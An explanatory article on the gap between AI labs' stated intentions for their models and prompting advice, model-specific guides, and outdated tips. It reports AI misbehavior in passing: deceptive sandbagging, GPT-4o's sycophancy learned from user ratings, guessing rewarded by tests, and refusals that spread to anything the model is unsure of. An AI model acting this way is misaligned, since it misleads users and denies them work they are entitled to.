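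Users who tell a model not to be lazy are also asking for behavior that is already in the Spec. OpenAI's models should take on laborious tasks "without complaint or hesitation" and prefer finished work to work the user must complete. In one example, a user asks for a list of every week between November 27, 2023, and May 4, 2024. The model should write out the whole list rather than give the number of weeks and recommend a date calculator. (OpenAI's sample answer ends with a week starting on "Mon 4/28", which was a Sunday in 2024, so even a complete list needs checking.) If a reply would exceed the length limit, the model should do the first part and offer to continue.

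*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, another post by thezvi, quotes a passage from the constitution saying that if Claude helps with a task, even partly, it should either do so "to the best of its ability" or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic contrasts this with deceptive sandbagging, which is deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best the model can do. A user who thinks Claude saves its best work for people who offer a tip is accusing it of roughly this kind of sandbagging.

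But these are intentions for the model, and a product's settings can also reduce effort. OpenAI notes that the Spec doesn't describe the entire product. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on January 10, 2026, the company shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time at the Standard and Light settings because users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake and didn't restore it until February 4. Users of these settings who complained that ChatGPT had stopped trying as hard were right, though the Spec's rule about laborious tasks hadn't changed.

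### What the user meant

People who write ALWAYS and NEVER, or try to close every loophole, seem to expect a model to read their words literally. A root rule requires OpenAI's models to also consider "the underlying intent and context." For example, a company's cooking-advice chatbot should steer a user who asks for sports news back to food, even though nobody told it to avoid sports.

The model must also avoid doing more than the user wants, and the same request can call for different behavior depending on who will read the answer. In another example, a developer asks a model to label the data types in a Python function and output only the modified code. The function is supposed to find the smallest number in a list, but it starts from 0, so it returns 0 for any list of positive numbers. The model should add the labels and leave the bug alone, because its output may go straight into another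 program. If a person makes the request in a chat, the model should also point out the bug.

OpenAI treats a request for code with no formatting as a sign that a program will read the output. A chat user who copies "output only the code, with no formatting" from a programmers' guide may therefore miss a useful warning.

Anthropic's advice suggests that users shouldn't rely too much on a model to infer what they mean. Anthropic warns that when a user writes "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even if the user wanted it to make them. *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025), an article filed under the company's Claude apps, advises readers not to assume that "the AI reads minds".

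### Why behavior differs from intent

Part of the gap between the Spec and the models' behavior is deliberate, because OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe how its models should behave up to three months in the future. Current models may therefore not yet be trained to follow the latest version.

Training can also teach the opposite of what a company wants. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o overly sycophantic, although the Spec discouraged this. According to *SpecEval* (2025), OpenAI said that contributing factors included changes meant to make better use of feedback, such as a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users often can't tell whether an answer they like is right, so a model rewarded for good ratings can learn to please them. Similarly, a model graded by tests that give no credit for "I don't know" can learn to guess.

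OpenAI explains that a model may also behave well in training for the wrong reason and then behave differently in new situations. Suppose a company rewards a model for declining 10,000 questions about the birthdays of obscure people. The model could learn to decline whenever it is unsure, or only when the question is about a birthday. Both would earn the same reward, so the company would see the difference only when someone asked about something else the model was unsure of, such as the weight limit of an elevator. Something similar may explain why the models tested by Ling and colleagues chose "Cerulean" almost as often as "Unknown".

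Anthropic explains the reasons for what it wants in Claude's constitution because it thinks a thorough explanation is more likely to cultivate good values during training. This is plausible, since a model that has learned the purpose of a rule can use it as a guide when the rule doesn't quite fit. But Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and promises to be open about how Claude's behavior differs from it, for example in system cards, the technical reports it publishes on its models.

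OpenAI measures how well its models follow the Spec with a set of test scenarios that cover as many of its statements as possible. Newer models comply better, though OpenAI acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The tests use only a small number of representative examples, so they reveal little about the unusual situations that training is also likely to miss.

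It may therefore be sensible to repeat an instruction that a model should already follow. In its article for users of the Claude apps, Anthropic itself suggests giving the model explicit permission to express uncertainty, as in "If the data is insufficient to draw conclusions, say so rather than speculating". Claude wouldn't need this permission if training had fully achieved the constitution's aims.

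### Nine guides for programmers

The most precise advice on wording is in technical guides for people who build software with the models. In November 2026, Anthropic's page for developers linked to nine guides for particular models or pairs of models, each with its own list of behaviors to watch for:

| Guide | Some of the topics listed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Response length, literal instruction following |
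| Claude Opus 5 | Verbosity, too much verification |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Prompts written for use without thinking |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Response length, literal instruction following |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Initiative, verification on coding tasks |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Stopping early in long agent prompts |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claims about progress in long runs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Formatting, density of writing |
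| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Finishing long tasks, caution that builds up |

Eight of the nine also list effort, so even "try harder" may need different wording or a different setting depending on the model. Anthropic tells developers to treat a technique that names a specific model "as measured on that model" and to retest it before using it with another. Prompting folklore usually spreads without this warning, and often without the model's name.

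OpenAI also gives advice for specific models. Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation, records that on July 9, 2026, OpenAI added separate guides to using and prompting eight models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6.

People who only chat with these models have little reason to read such guides and are unlikely to read the Spec, which was already 63 pages long in February 2025, according to *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*, techyes' copy of an article from The Verge. The advice aimed at these users is more general. Google's guide for users of the Gemini assistant says that a persona supplies expertise, and Microsoft recommends basic etiquette with Copilot. Anthropic's article for the Claude apps includes examples anyone could use, such as a more specific request for a diet plan, but also Python code that only programmers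 would understand.

OpenAI publishes release notes for ChatGPT in its help center. Most of them describe changes to the product rather than how users should change their prompts. The notes from late January to late May 2026 list five changes to the style or tone of ChatGPT's Instant models. On March 16, for instance, OpenAI reduced teaser phrases such as "If you want…". Users who had banned such phrases in their custom instructions would have had less need for the ban after that, but they would have had to read the notes to know why.

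### Advice that outlives its model

Users cannot always tell when prompting advice is out of date. In November 2025, Anthropic's article on best practices for 2026 recommended prefilling as "particularly powerful" for controlling the format of an answer. In prefilling, a programmer writes the first words of Claude's answer and the model continues from there. Anthropic dropped support for prefilling starting with the Claude 4.6 models, and a programmer who tries it with those models or later ones gets an error message. But a user who adds an outdated threat or compliment gets an ordinary answer, with no indication that the phrase no longer does anything.

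Users may not notice that the model has changed. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models, according to OpenAI. Instructions that users had written for GPT-5.1 in those conversations then applied to a model that might need different ones. By the time OpenAI published its eight guides in July, it had removed at least three of the models they covered (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1) from ChatGPT. The guides can still help programmers, who often have access to older models for longer, but a ChatGPT user who finds one may be reading about a model they can't select.

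Research has the same problem. Researchers used GPT-4o in the Wharton tests of politeness, threats and roles, and in the Penn State experiment on rudeness. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Articles that recommend insulting ChatGPT are still online, and readers have to look closely to find out which model the researchers tested.

OpenAI's own rules for its models have included outdated advice. In October 2025, the Spec still told models without hidden reasoning to work through hard problems before answering, the same idea as "think step by step". In March 2026, OpenAI explained that its current models learn to do this in training. An update that August removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models", probably including this passage. If so, OpenAI took about five months to delete advice it had already described as unnecessary, even with staff to maintain the document.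 Users who wrote custom instructions in 2024 are unlikely to update them any faster.

According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5, a developer can type a single command to have Codex update a project's prompts for that model.

### Letting the product adapt

Joanne Jang of OpenAI argued in February 2025 that people shouldn't have to engineer their prompts to stop a model from simply agreeing with them, according to techyes. On this view, prompting folklore exists because the products are unfinished, and developers should fix the products rather than teach users how models work.

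When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025, it made ChatGPT a single system that switches between models automatically. OpenAI says users can now choose how long some models think and adjust ChatGPT's warmth or use of emoji in a menu. A labeled setting is better than a magic phrase in a prompt because the company built it to do something specific and can update it when the model changes.

A model can also tell users about its defaults. In one of the Spec's examples, a frustrated user writes, "I don't want to hear about both sides!" The model explains that it tries to be balanced by default, agrees to take the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation, and adds that the user can ask for this in future conversations too. This is more useful than a guide on another website, because the user learns about the default when it gets in the way.

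But automatic adaptation can go wrong without users knowing why. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o appeared two months after Jang's remark, when OpenAI had been trying to make better use of what users liked. The shorter thinking times of January 2026 also responded to users' preferences, and people who would rather have waited for a better answer had to notice the change and choose another setting.

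Adaptation works best for preferences that a product can learn from a user's choices, such as tone and length. The right level of caution is harder to infer because it depends on what the user will do with the answer. OpenAI writes that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation or how they will use its output. A lawyer preparing a case and a novelist writing a courtroom scene could both ask for a precedent on the same point of law. The lawyer has to specify that an invented case would be worse than none, unless the chatbot already has information about their work.
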